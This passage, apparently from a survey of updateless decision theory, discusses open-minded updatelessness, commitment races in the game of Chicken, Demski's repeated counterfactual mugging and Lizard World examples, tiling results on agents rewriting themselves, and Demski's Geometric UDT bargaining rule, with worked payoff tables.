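Clifton answered that if an agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded could harm it, such as other agents who would punish it, and finds them likely enough, then OMU can itself recommend closing its mind. If the agent knows of no such reason, Clifton argued, expecting harm would be arbitrary, so it should stay open-minded. Clifton accepted Soto's point in the first case, but denied that it counts against OMU as a standard for what an agent ought to do.

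This is a good defense of the standard, but it doesn't solve Soto's practical problem. In the first case, the agent uses its current prior to weigh the dangers of open-mindedness, so if that prior is immature, the agent may close its mind for a bad reason. The second case may also be rare among agents that understand commitment races, because they know that others could dare on purpose to influence them.

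Kokotajlo argued in the discussion of the original proposal that agents can influence each other's priors by acting in ways nobody had thought of. An opponent who knows that Alice is open-minded might adopt some strange commitment, wait for her to notice it, and expect her to conclude that she should have planned to give way all along. Others would see the same opportunity, and the commitment race would begin again. Clifton replied that OMU only gives others an incentive to make Alice aware of things she would have wanted to be aware of anyway.

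That reply works if she then gives the new possibility the right weight, which is hard. An opponent who commits to daring because open-minded drivers give way is a normal predictor, and would have swerved for a driver who never gives way. But she can't tell its dare from a crazy predictor's. If she counts such opponents as crazy, her p is too high and she yields too often.

Kokotajlo granted that an agent's reconstructed prior is probably harder to manipulate than its updated beliefs. Once Alice has considered crazy predictors, another dare of the same kind doesn't change her prior, so an adversary needs a new idea each time. He wanted to see how much of the problem this solves, but he found it plausible that such an agent does better than one that simply responds to threats.

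He was more suspicious of the reconstructed prior itself. To find the p she should have had, Alice has to remove the evidence she has gathered since time 0 and keep whatever she has worked out by reasoning. Kokotajlo doubted that the two separate cleanly, and in Alice's case the distinction can change her choice. Suppose general reasoning about bargainers puts p at 0.05. She should then dare. But she is committed to always daring, so a normal predictor would have swerved. If she counts the dare she has seen as evidence, p rises to 1 and she swerves. She has to let that dare suggest the possibility to her without counting it as evidence for the possibility. People find this hard, and nobody has given a procedure for it.

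Even with a clean separation, Kokotajlo thought the race would continue over reasoning, because agents discover possibilities and improve their priors by thinking, and others can foresee the results. Another participant answered that this difficulty affects every decision theory that assigns probabilities to logical facts. That is true, but it means OMU also has the difficulty Soto described for digits of pi. Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty for later work.

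### What has to be in place beforehand

Open-minded updatelessness most directly addresses immature priors that leave out a hypothesis. It can also address priors that rest on bad principles. Clifton later explained that the original idea included revising a prior after reflecting on how to set priors, although the worked examples cover only new possibilities. The idea does little about poor calibration. If the negotiator who demands $80 never thinks of anything new, it will keep making that demand no matter how many counterparts refuse. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* extends the idea to ordinary evidence to handle such cases.

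The discovery also has to come in time. Alice can choose only among policies that fit what she has already done, so if she has thrown out her steering wheel, thinking of crazy predictors doesn't help her. The two AIs with clashing ideas of fairness would have a better chance of avoiding conflict if they were open-minded. If A realizes before the talks collapse that a reasonable counterpart might measure fairness differently and refuse to move, it gives way if its revised prior puts the chance of this above one third, the same threshold as when it feared that B had already committed. But if A has already rewritten its code to attack anyone who demands more than the Nash solution allows, the discovery won't change what it does.

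An agent must also adopt open-mindedness before it becomes closed-minded. Meacham's rule requires no earlier plan or promise, so an updateful agent could adopt it at any time. A closed-minded Alice can't, because she judges every change to her policy by her old prior. Under that prior, crazy predictors don't exist, always daring is worth 0, and becoming open-minded would only lead a normal predictor to dare, leaving her with −1. She would reject open-mindedness even after seeing why she needed it. Macé and colleagues hope that this line of work will eventually lead to concrete advice for the people who oversee early AGIs. Such advice would have to reach an AI before it made a commitment like Alice's.

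## An agent asked to pay every week on the same coin toss

Open-minded updatelessness helps an agent that thinks of a new possibility. But an agent that knew all the possibilities from the start can still act for years as though it had never learned which one came true. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) opens with such a case.

### Paying for the hundredth time

The case begins as an ordinary counterfactual mugging with the sides of the coin swapped. The coin lands tails, the predictor asks for $100, and an updateless agent pays because heads would have brought it $10,000. A week later the predictor asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have come just as often and given the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid after tails.

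Under the prior, each payment has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), whether in week 1 or week 100, so UDT pays forever. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, values every dollar equally, and discounts later money so that the total stays finite. If each week counts 1% less than the week before, paying forever has an expected value of $495,000 before the toss.

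After a hundred weeks the agent has paid $10,000 and will never get anything back. Demski suspects that many readers who were glad to pay at first will now feel foolish for spending so much on a world that never existed. Paying would feel different with a new coin each week, because the agent would win about half the tosses and be about $495,000 ahead after a hundred weeks. With a single coin, it either wins every week or loses every week. For readers who would still pay, Demski replaces the coin with a digit of pi, so that the payments benefit a world in which mathematics came out differently.

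Some commenters saw nothing wrong with paying. One compared the case to a predictor that shows up once and asks for a recurring payment, and another noted that the agent learns nothing relevant as the weeks pass. Both points are correct. When it first paid, the agent already knew the coin had landed tails, so new evidence can't explain why paying would be right in week 1 and wrong in week 100. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already agree, and said he found the next one more convincing.

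### Lizard World

Suppose the agent's prior gives some probability to a world run by Lizards, who value updateful behavior for its own sake. The Lizards richly reward any agent whose whole policy, including what it would do on Earth, follows updateful decision theory. The agent turns out to live on Earth, where the predictor offers it the coin deal once.

Let h be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the Lizards' reward. A policy of paying on Earth is worth (1 − h) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth h × R. The agent refuses if R is large enough:

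| Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward above which the agent refuses on Earth |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About $4.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About $4.95 billion |

The agent refuses to pay even if it is certain that it is on Earth and will never meet a Lizard. An updateless agent in the one-off game could likewise refuse because of a second predictor it knew it had not met, though that predictor was more plausible than the Lizard.

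Other imaginary worlds could reward other behavior. Suppose a negotiator correctly believes that demanding $80 out of $100 is worth $24 and that asking for half is worth $50. If its prior gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a world that pays $26,000 to anyone whose policy on Earth is to demand $80, it will demand $80. Better information about its counterparts won't help, because its beliefs about them are already correct.

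### Why learners need the priors that cause the trouble

An agent could avoid this by starting with a prior that contains only sensible worlds, but somebody would have to know in advance which worlds those are. An agent that has to find out for itself needs a broad prior, since it can't learn that it lives in a world its prior rules out. A standard choice is Solomonoff's prior, which gives some probability to every world a computer program could generate, including many strange ones, and more to worlds with shorter programs.

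This does little harm to an updateful agent, because the evidence soon removes Lizard World from its calculations. An updateless agent also uses evidence, but only where nothing in another branch gives it a reason not to. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. The predictor asks for $10 if the coin lands on one side, and if it lands on the other, pays $100 if it predicts the agent would have paid. The agent first watches some demonstration tosses, which, suppose, put the chance of the losing side at 95%. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, and UDT refuses. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, UDT pays, because the coin is fair on average. A broad prior gives UDT many bad reasons to ignore evidence in this way.

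One commenter objected that updateful agents have a similar problem. Someone might believe in a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski replied that for an updateful agent, evidence can count against the god, a preference for simple hypotheses can make the god improbable, and a teacher can correct the agent's estimates of what apples are worth. None of these does much to protect an updateless agent from Lizard World. Evidence and corrections leave the prior probability unchanged, and only the prior probability counts. A preference for simplicity helps little, because the Lizards may reward the same behavior in many worlds, so the hypothesis doesn't have to single out Earth.

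Another commenter thought the strange worlds might cancel out, with a given action punished in as many as reward it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but didn't expect everything to cancel, and the cancellation would have to be nearly exact. Suppose worlds where refusing the coin deal pays $50 million have a total probability of 0.0011, and worlds where accepting it pays the same have 0.0010. The difference adds $5,000 to the expected value of refusing, which is enough to make the agent refuse.

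### Two conditions for learning

Demski states what is missing as two formal conditions. Let P₀ be the agent's starting prior, and let Pₙ be the result of updating P₀ on everything the agent has observed up to time n.

**Learning-UDT:** for every n there is a time tₙ after which all of the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ.

**Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f never decreases and grows without limit.

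Learning-UDT is demanding because it also applies to n = 0, so in the long run the agent's decisions must be best by both its original prior and every later version of it. No agent can satisfy this in the weekly coin game, because paying is best by P₀ and refusing is best by any prior that takes the tails into account. The condition is therefore a test of whether a prior and a world allow an updateless agent to learn.

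Eventual Learning only requires the agent to take each fact into account at some point. Suppose it always uses the beliefs it held ten weeks ago, and learned of the tails in week 1. For ten weeks it judges by beliefs from before the toss and pays, which costs it $1,000. From week 11 it refuses. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have paid for those ten weeks, a total of $100,000. Ignoring discounting, different delays compare as follows:

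| Delay before the agent uses the result | Loses after tails | Gains after heads | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (updateful) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 weeks | $1,000 | $100,000 | $49,500 |
| 100 weeks | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 |

If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the ten-week agent pays every time, because its beliefs always predate the latest toss. It also stops obeying the Lizards ten weeks after it concludes that it is on Earth.

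Eventual Learning doesn't specify how long the delay should be. By the original prior, each extra week adds $4,950, so a longer delay always looks better. An agent with no delay also satisfies the condition as written, although Demski wants an agent that learns slowly enough to pay when each week brings a new coin. He uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can refuse to learn, but doesn't endorse it as a rule of rationality. An agent could also stay with plain UDT and use a prior that limits how much one branch can affect another, as Diffractor's restricted environments do. Demski compares such a limit to the assumption in learning theory that the world contains no deadly traps. That assumption may be false, but without something like it nobody can show that exploring is safe.

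### The objection that the agent would undo its own learning

Demski has an imaginary critic reply that any agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Before the toss, the ten-week agent would accept an offer to remove its delay rule and make it pay forever. Over a hundred weeks, that change is worth $445,500 to it. It would also accept at any time in the first ten weeks after seeing the tails, because it is still judging by beliefs from before the toss. An agent that can edit its own code could therefore delete its capacity to learn about this coin before ever using it. The critic also rejects a limit on the prior, since nothing stops a real predictor from coming back every week, and an agent that assumes otherwise is deluding itself.

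Demski answers in part that the critic assumes the prior is good. If it is, updatelessness does at least as well as updating. But the prior may supply bad reasons, as with the Lizards. The critic says that an agent can rely only on its prior, because it always calculates that its own beliefs are the best ones to have. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write out in full. Alice can reasonably expect Bob's beliefs, or her own beliefs next year, to be more accurate than her current ones, even if she doesn't know what those beliefs are.

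He then imagines that researchers know exactly what humans value and only have to choose a prior for an updateless AI. A very broad prior would make the AI sacrifice human interests for the sake of worlds that people don't believe in, and a very well-informed one would make it refuse bargains that people would want it to keep. The natural choice is the prior that humans have, but nobody knows exactly what that is. Suppose it is either Q₁ or Q₂, that the AI could find out which, and that acting on Q₂ would be a catastrophe if Q₁ is right. People would want the AI to find out and act on the answer, rather than act forever on an even mixture of the two. Demski thinks that people, too, are still working out which prior is correct, so they should update on what they learn about it.

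One commenter doubted that this requires more than ordinary UDT, because a policy can already include the clause "find out which is right and act on it". An example from the discussion shows when an updateless agent would reject such a policy. An AI thinks it equally likely that people value rainbows or puppies. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Finding out first is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, and always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the AI finds out. But suppose that, on either hypothesis, people care just as much about what happens in the world where the other hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while finding out first is still worth 95, so the AI makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. A broad prior is likely to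 include hypotheses like these, and an updateless agent can't discard them as it learns.

Learning which prior is correct would free an agent from the Lizards, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to stop paying on the weekly coin toss. If the coin was fair, one half was the right prior probability, and tails is no evidence against it. An agent that updated only on which prior was correct would keep paying in week 100, while one that followed Eventual Learning would stop. So Demski's best argument for updating doesn't support the intuition he started with.

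Martín Soto raised a different objection. When an agent learns which beliefs it endorses, it learns another fact about the world, and another agent could punish it for acting on that fact too. Demski was willing to assume this problem away to get clean results, and suggested that the agent accept the predictor's offer only some of the time, to gain part of the benefit without giving up too much. Soto replied that each week the agent still faces the full choice between learning and sticking to its policy.

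Cole Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), argues that updatelessness can lead an agent to follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth prefers an agent that uses everything it currently knows to decide which commitments to make. But such an agent might start rewriting itself as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth concludes that nobody should give a new agent the tools to modify itself unless they can undo the changes and restart it.

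### Whether updateless agents stay updateless

Demski also answered in 2024 that nobody had proved that an agent using UDT would not want to rewrite itself. Researchers say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent does not want to change them over time. In 2025 Demski and colleagues proved tiling results for both early versions of UDT, which weakened that answer.

They show that UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if rewards depend only on behavior. For every policy that involves self-rewriting, another produces the same behavior without it, so the two are equally good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response in advance and leaves no later decision for the agent to trust.

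UDT1 picks one response at a time, which is closer to how a real agent would work, but their proof for it needs stronger assumptions. Each rewrite may change only one response, and the agent must know that its later choices will follow UDT1. It must also value its later choice as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

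A 2026 extension, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces that foresight with learning. The agent may misjudge its later choices, but as its estimates improve, its preference for rewriting itself shrinks to zero on average over time. The proof needs either an assumption about how the agent's choices in different branches are related, such as statistical independence, or a commitment by the agent to keep trying every combination of actions at an ever lower rate. An agent that makes only one decision can't make that commitment. Rewrites still affect one response at a time, and the proof doesn't yet cover a successor that runs on its own separate beliefs.

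An average that shrinks to zero is weak protection against a permanent change. An agent that strongly wanted to rewrite itself only in weeks 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 could still have an average that goes to zero, but a single irreversible rewrite in week 1 would bind it. Its estimates are also at their worst early on. The theorems are about agents that follow UDT, so they don't show that the ten-week agent would keep its delay.

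Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives a reason to doubt that tiling holds in general. Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. An updateless successor would pay, because its choice is evidence about what a similar successor of Bob's will do. If Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob builds a similar successor, paying looks worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 to her successor. But Alice's own decision about what to build tells her nothing about Bob's side, so to her the payment is a pure loss, and she builds a successor that never pays. In the discussion of Demski's essay, a commenter argued that an updateless agent would have the same reason not to build an updateless successor. Demski answered that a tiling proof can assume that a decision is evidence for the same things as an earlier rewrite that forces it.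 The commenter called this a big assumption, since a human programming an AI today probably resembles other humans more than they resemble the superintelligence that acts on the program a thousand years later.

In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski describes the need to supply a prior as a real drawback of UDT, since CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs. He suggests storing the prior as part of the agent's current state, which would let the prior change and lead to a form of open-minded updatelessness. He also allows that an agent may reasonably turn down the coin deal if it cares about the actual world rather than the one where the coin landed the other way. According to his profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, he now gives lower priority to combining UDT with learning and studies when one updateful learner should trust another.

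### A slow return to the evidence in a dispute

A delay can't help Alice in Chicken, because she has to respond to a dare within seconds, but it can help in a long dispute. Suppose A, the AI that believes in the Nash solution, insists on five of the ten units, while B insists on 6.67. If neither ever updates, both get nothing. If A uses beliefs that are ten weeks old, it takes B's refusal into account from week 11 and settles for 3.33. If the units lose 5% of their value in each week of deadlock, A's share is worth about 2 by then, which is better than nothing. But A could lose more than that by fighting during the deadlock. If fighting took one unit a week from A, it would lose 10 units before it gave way.

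So far B has been unable to give way. Now suppose B is free to concede but knows about A's delay. Against an A that would never move, B would concede at once and take 5. Against the ten-week A, it can hold out:

| Value lost per week | B gets by conceding at once | B gets by waiting | What B does | A gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 3.99 | Concedes | 5 |
| 2% | 5 | 5.45 | Waits | 2.72 |
| 0% | 5 | 6.67 | Waits | 3.33 |

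With a ten-week delay, A's demand deters B only if each week of deadlock destroys more than about 2.8% of the value. If each week destroys 1%, A needs a delay of 29 weeks, and if it destroys nothing, no finite delay is long enough. When B waits, A would have been better off updating immediately, because it could have had 3.33 in week 1. If deadlock destroys nothing, A would have been no worse off updating immediately.

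If B can also choose a delay, whoever has the longer one tends to win, so each side gains by committing to a longer delay before the other does. B can also avoid the wait by announcing its commitment more than ten weeks before the talks begin. The announcement is then already part of A's beliefs when the talks start, so A gives way on the first day. To prevent this, A would have to disregard the announcement for ten weeks from the start of the talks, however long ago it heard it.

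## Letting the hypotheses in the prior bargain with each other

A delay lets an agent hold a firm stance for a while, but somebody has to choose how long. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) proposes a different repair. The agent still chooses one policy in advance, but it treats the hypotheses in its prior as parties to a negotiation instead of maximizing average value. It looks for a policy that leaves it at least as well off under each hypothesis as an updateful agent would be. Demski presents this as an explicit model of some ideas from open-minded updatelessness, which he had defended in 2024 without a concrete proposal.

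### Four policies for puppies and rainbows

People who build a superintelligence might want it to be updateless, so that it has no reason to rewrite itself. They might also want it to learn what people value, because human values are too complicated to write down. To test whether these two goals conflict, Demski returns to the AI that doesn't know whether people value rainbows (worth 100) or puppies (worth 90), but can find out within three seconds of starting up. Making the wrong one is worth nothing. The table covers all four of the AI's possible policies.

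| Policy | Expected value if people care only about their own world | Expected value if they care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Make whatever people value | 95 | 95 |

UDT acts on what it learns in the middle column but always makes rainbows in the last column. Demski calls hypotheses that care about other worlds in this way "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to Diffractor.

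With these numbers, UDT ignores the evidence only if people care more than 90% as much about the other world as about their own. If a universe of puppies scored 10 instead of 90, the threshold would be 10%.

It is possible to care about a world that doesn't exist, because the actual world can contain facts about it. Somebody might simulate it in detail, and if mathematical statements are true or false, then mathematics includes a description of it. Demski's example is a person who values puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical universe on a grid, even when nobody is running it. Beliefs can have the same effect as values. An AI that cares only about real puppies still has to consider both worlds if it believes that a powerful being simulates rainbow-world and creates or destroys real puppies according to what the AI does there. Demski is unwilling to give all such hypotheses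 zero probability, because human values may well be nosy.

### Maximizing the product of the gains

The agent first divides its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. It then takes as its fallback the policy π_b that an updateful agent would follow. Negotiators call a fallback of this kind a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". For each policy π, the agent calculates how much it would gain over the fallback if a given hypothesis were true, does the same for every other hypothesis, and multiplies the gains. It adopts the policy with the largest product, which is the Nash bargaining solution with the fallback as the disagreement point:

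maximize Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)], multiplied over every Hᵢ.

Demski also gives a version that raises each gain to the power P(Hᵢ), so that likelier hypotheses count for more.

Both versions need the constraint that no gain is negative. Demski implies this by promising that no hypothesis does worse than under the fallback, but the formula alone doesn't ensure it. As a commenter pointed out, the product of two losses is positive, so the formula could select a policy that is worse than the fallback under both hypotheses.

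The same commenter mistakenly worried that in the weighted version, gains smaller than 1 would give unlikely hypotheses too much influence. Changing the units of the gains multiplies the product by the same constant for every policy, so it doesn't change their ranking. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make this point about the same weighted formula, which they apply to people unsure which moral theory is true.

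They also show that listing a theory twice doesn't affect the weighted formula. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses have to divide a gain of 90. The unweighted formula gives each 45, but if the agent lists one of them as two identical copies, the copies together get 60 and the other hypothesis gets 30. If the copies have weights of one quarter each and the other hypothesis has a weight of one half, the copies together get 45 and the other hypothesis still gets 45.

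In the nosy version of puppies and rainbows, suppose the AI devotes a share a of rainbow-world and a share b of puppy-world to rainbows. Compared with the fallback of making whatever people value, it gains 100 × (a + b − 1) if people value rainbows and 90 × (1 − a − b) if they value puppies. If one gain is positive the other is negative, so under the rule the AI can't improve on the fallback, and people get what they value. Strictly, the rule ranks the fallback equal to other policies with a + b = 1, including making the wrong thing in both worlds. The tie disappears if people care even slightly more about their own world, because the constraint then allows only the fallback.

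The rule can also improve on the fallback. Suppose an AI can make 100 units of each product in the world where people don't value it, but only 60 in the world where they do. An updateful AI makes 60 units of whatever people value. If people care equally about both worlds, making the product they don't value in each world is worth 100 under either hypothesis, so the rule chooses that. People who love rainbows would then get only puppies, and the rainbows meant to compensate them would be in a world that doesn't exist.

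### Honest and fair priors

The rule selects a Pareto-optimal policy, one where no other policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. Complete class theorems guarantee that any such policy maximizes expected utility for some prior. Demski calls the agent's actual prior its honest prior, and calls a prior that would justify the chosen policy a fair prior. In the nosy example, the honest prior assigns rainbows a probability of 50%. Making whatever people value is optimal only for a prior that assigns rainbows 9/19, about 47%, where all four policies tie. So a small change to the prior is enough to stop the AI from ignoring the evidence.

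Pareto optimality alone guarantees very little, since always making rainbows is also Pareto-optimal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers two players who share control of a machine. It notes that serving one player and disregarding the other is Pareto-optimal, though no two nations would agree to it, so it likewise requires that each player do at least as well as they would without a deal.

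A commenter on *Geometric UDT* argued that the AI was right to make rainbows, because if people care equally about both worlds, it doesn't matter which one they are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed for the case where an even mixture of rainbows and puppies accurately describes what people want. If the mixture instead reflects uncertainty about what they want, he argued, an AI that found out would serve them best. The commenter answered that people with nosy values gain nothing in expectation when the AI finds out. Demski replied that the new rule is better by people's true values, whatever those are.

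The numbers don't support that. If people value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them and the new rule 100. If they value puppies, the figures are 0 and 90, so the new rule is better only in this second case. Its worst outcome is better, 90 instead of 0, but it is worth 5 less on average. Demski mentions that one could defend this tradeoff by treating the doubt as too deep to assign probabilities, though he says that wasn't his argument.

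A better reason to doubt the average is that it depends on the units. If a universe of puppies scored 110 instead of 90, UDT would always make puppies. Nobody has a scale for comparing what rainbows are worth to rainbow-lovers with what puppies are worth to puppy-lovers, and maximizing the product of gains doesn't require one. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters for moral theories. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, count avoiding such comparisons among the advantages of bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a form of averaging in their 2019 draft, but the version published in 2024 leaves the question open.

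Another commenter proposed a simpler fix, in which the AI matches its output to what it learns about people in its own world and doesn't care about the rest. That would work in the example, but it would also stop the AI from serving people whose values really are nosy, and it wouldn't help where the nosiness comes from beliefs.

### Alice always yields

*Geometric UDT* doesn't discuss Chicken, but the result follows from the payoffs that Macé and colleagues use. Alice has two hypotheses, that the predictor is normal and that it is crazy. The updateful fallback is to swerve after a dare, which gets her −1 under both. Always daring gets her 0 if the predictor is normal and −10 if it is crazy. Relative to the fallback, that is a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, so the constraint rules it out. Randomizing doesn't help, because daring with probability x after a dare gets her −1 − 9x against a crazy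 predictor, which is below −1 for any x above zero.

Alice therefore yields, whatever probability p she gives the crazy type. She never crashes, but every normal predictor dares. The next table compares this with UDT, including an Alice who froze p at 0.02.

| Correct p | UDT with the correct p | UDT with p frozen at 0.02 | Geometric UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 0.4 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

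Under the rule, Alice loses 0.8 if her early estimate was right and avoids losing 3 if the correct figure was 0.4. The rule would be worth adopting if she thought the second case had more than about a 21% chance. Her honest prior may be 2%, but she acts as if p were above 10%.

Chicken also shows why the constraint has to be explicit. Suppose Alice lists two kinds of crazy predictor, those that committed before reading her policy and those that insist on some unusual idea of fairness. Always daring now has gains of 1, −9 and −9, whose product is 81 because the two negatives cancel. Without the constraint, adding the second kind of predictor would lead Alice to commit to daring, even though it is another reason not to dare.

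The rule gives no protection against a hypothesis that isn't on the list. If Alice has thought only of normal predictors, always daring gains her 1, so she dares and crashes into the first crazy predictor she meets. To avoid this, she would also need to be open-minded and divide her prior again whenever she thought of a new hypothesis. But that makes her easier to manipulate. With open-minded updatelessness, an adversary has to get her to give a new kind of stubborn predictor a probability above 1/10. With the bargaining rule, any probability is enough, so an adversary only has to mention a far-fetched kind.

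### How to divide the prior

Alice's result depends on her treating the two types of predictor as separate hypotheses. If she combines them into a single hypothesis, "there is a predictor", always daring gains her 1 − 10p over the fallback, so she dares whenever p is below 1/10, as under UDT. *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) states the general pattern that a single hypothesis containing every possible world gives ordinary UDT, and dividing the worlds finely enough gives updateful behavior.

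Dividing the prior as finely as possible can make the agent absurdly cautious. Suppose the predictor repeats the weekly coin deal for a hundred weeks, with a new toss each time. An agent that always pays loses money overall only if all hundred tosses land tails, which has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. But if the agent treats each sequence of tosses as a separate hypothesis, the constraint forbids it to commit to paying, because it would lose $10,000 under the all-tails hypothesis.

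In the weekly game with a single coin toss, neither way of dividing the prior into hypotheses produces the behavior Demski finds intuitive, which is to pay at first and stop later. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses to pay from the first week, because paying leaves it worse off under tails. If one hypothesis covers both, the agent pays forever.

A division in between suits immature priors better. Alice's hypotheses could be different theories of how common crazy predictors are. If their share is 2% under one theory and 40% under another, the fallback is worth −1 under both, while always daring is worth −0.2 under the first and −4 under the second, so she yields. If the share were 9% under the second theory, always daring would be worth −0.9 under it, and she would dare. Between these two policies, Alice commits to daring only if the share is below 10% under every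 theory she takes seriously. Averaging the theories is less strict. If she gave the 2% theory a weight of 90% and the 40% theory a weight of 10%, the average would be 5.8%, and Meacham's method would have her dare.

With this division, randomizing helps. Suppose the predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's, and it can foresee how likely she is to dare back but not whether she will. A probability just above 10% is enough to make a normal predictor swerve. If Alice dares back 11% of the time, she gets an average of −1.99 against a crazy predictor and 0 against a normal one. Her expected payoff is then about −0.04 under the first theory and −0.8 under the second, both better than −1. She still deters normal predictors, and she crashes in only 11% of her meetings with crazy ones. When the two types are separate hypotheses, the rule forbids this policy as well, since −1.99 is below −1.

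The weighted formula corrects only for duplicates, so it doesn't settle how to divide the prior into hypotheses. *Coherent Care* suggests dividing it by what the agent might turn out to care about. Two worlds belong to the same hypothesis if the agent would be content to trade one off against the other. On that view, an agent that wants money only in the real world would treat heads and tails as separate hypotheses in a counterfactual mugging. Similarly, Alice could separate the crazy predictor from the normal one or combine them, depending on whether she would accept a crash for the sake of games she isn't playing. Demski says this picture is not completely worked out.

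### Why the fallback matters

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Somebody has to choose the fallback for the results it gives. Demski chooses the updateful policy so that people get at least what they would expect from an updateful AI, whichever hypothesis is true. For the updateful policy, he suggests either updateful EDT or Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true.

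In Chicken, the fallback settles everything. Suppose Alice's fallback is her old plan of always daring. Yielding would then gain her 9 if the predictor is crazy and lose her 1 if it is normal, so the constraint keeps her daring. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider taking the worst available outcome under each hypothesis, which here is −1 for a normal predictor and −10 for a crazy one. They prove that with two options and this fallback, the weighted formula amounts to a lottery in which each hypothesis gets its preferred option with its own probability. If the predictor foresees how the lottery comes out, the results are:

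| Fallback | Alice's policy if p = 0.02 | Alice's policy if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful policy | Yields | Yields |
| Always daring | Dares | Dares |
| Worst outcome under each hypothesis | Dares 98% of the time | Dares 60% of the time |

Demski's fallback also has an odd effect in Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward agents whose whole policy is updateful. An updateful agent refuses to pay on Earth and would collect the Lizards' reward R. If Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses, paying on Earth loses R under the Lizard World hypothesis, so the fallback forbids paying, however small R is and however unlikely the Lizards are. Under UDT, the less likely the Lizards were, the larger R had to be to stop the agent from paying. The fallback works much better against the imaginary world that pays negotiators for demanding $80 on Earth. That demand earns less on Earth than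 asking for half, so the Earth hypothesis rules it out. The fallback therefore protects the agent from worlds that reward departures from updateful behavior, but it also prevents such departures whenever some world rewards updateful behavior.

The result can also change when the agent considers several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a problem, because nobody can plan for every decision at once. For example, suppose an insurer offers Alice cover that costs 0.5 and pays 10 if the predictor is crazy. If she buys it and always dares, she gets −0.5 against either type, compared with −1 for the fallback. Alice therefore buys the cover and dares if she considers the two decisions together, but yields if she considers Chicken alone.

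### Hypotheses that want opposite things

Demski acknowledges that the rule has a problem when the prior contains two hypotheses with exactly opposite values. No permitted policy can bring a gain under either one, because it would bring an equal loss under the other. If some agreement would gain 50 under a third hypothesis and leave the pair unaffected, the product is 50 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the fallback, so the rule is indifferent between the agreement and no agreement. A commenter asked whether a single opposed pair is enough to cause this problem, and Demski confirmed that it is.

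Partial opposition does much less harm. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor torn between a theory on which more births are good and one on which they are bad. If the donor splits the money between a fertility program and a contraception program, the two cancel out. Both theories agree that bed nets against malaria do some good. Suppose each program is worth 10 under one theory and −10 under the other, and bed nets are worth 4 under both. If the split is the fallback, bed nets gain 4 under each theory, so the product of the gains is 16 and the donor should fund them.

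If only one pair of hypotheses is opposed, a simple repair is to leave out of the product any hypothesis under which no permitted policy brings a gain, while still forbidding losses under it. The agreement worth 50 would then be possible. This doesn't help if the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning. Every departure from the fallback is then a loss under some hypothesis, so the agent behaves updatefully.

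For such priors, Demski suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for a "winning coalition", a set of hypotheses chosen to include human values with very high probability. The agent could then ignore losses under the remaining hypotheses. But someone has to decide which hypotheses to leave out, and in Chicken that decision can lead to a crash again. If Alice excludes the crazy predictor because it seems too unlikely, she will always dare under this rule.

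## Commitments that leave part of the decision open

An agent that follows Demski's bargaining rule still fixes its whole policy at the start. An agent could instead fix only part of its policy early and decide the rest when it knows more. Much of the work on these partial commitments comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organization that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs.

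### Committing first and bargaining later

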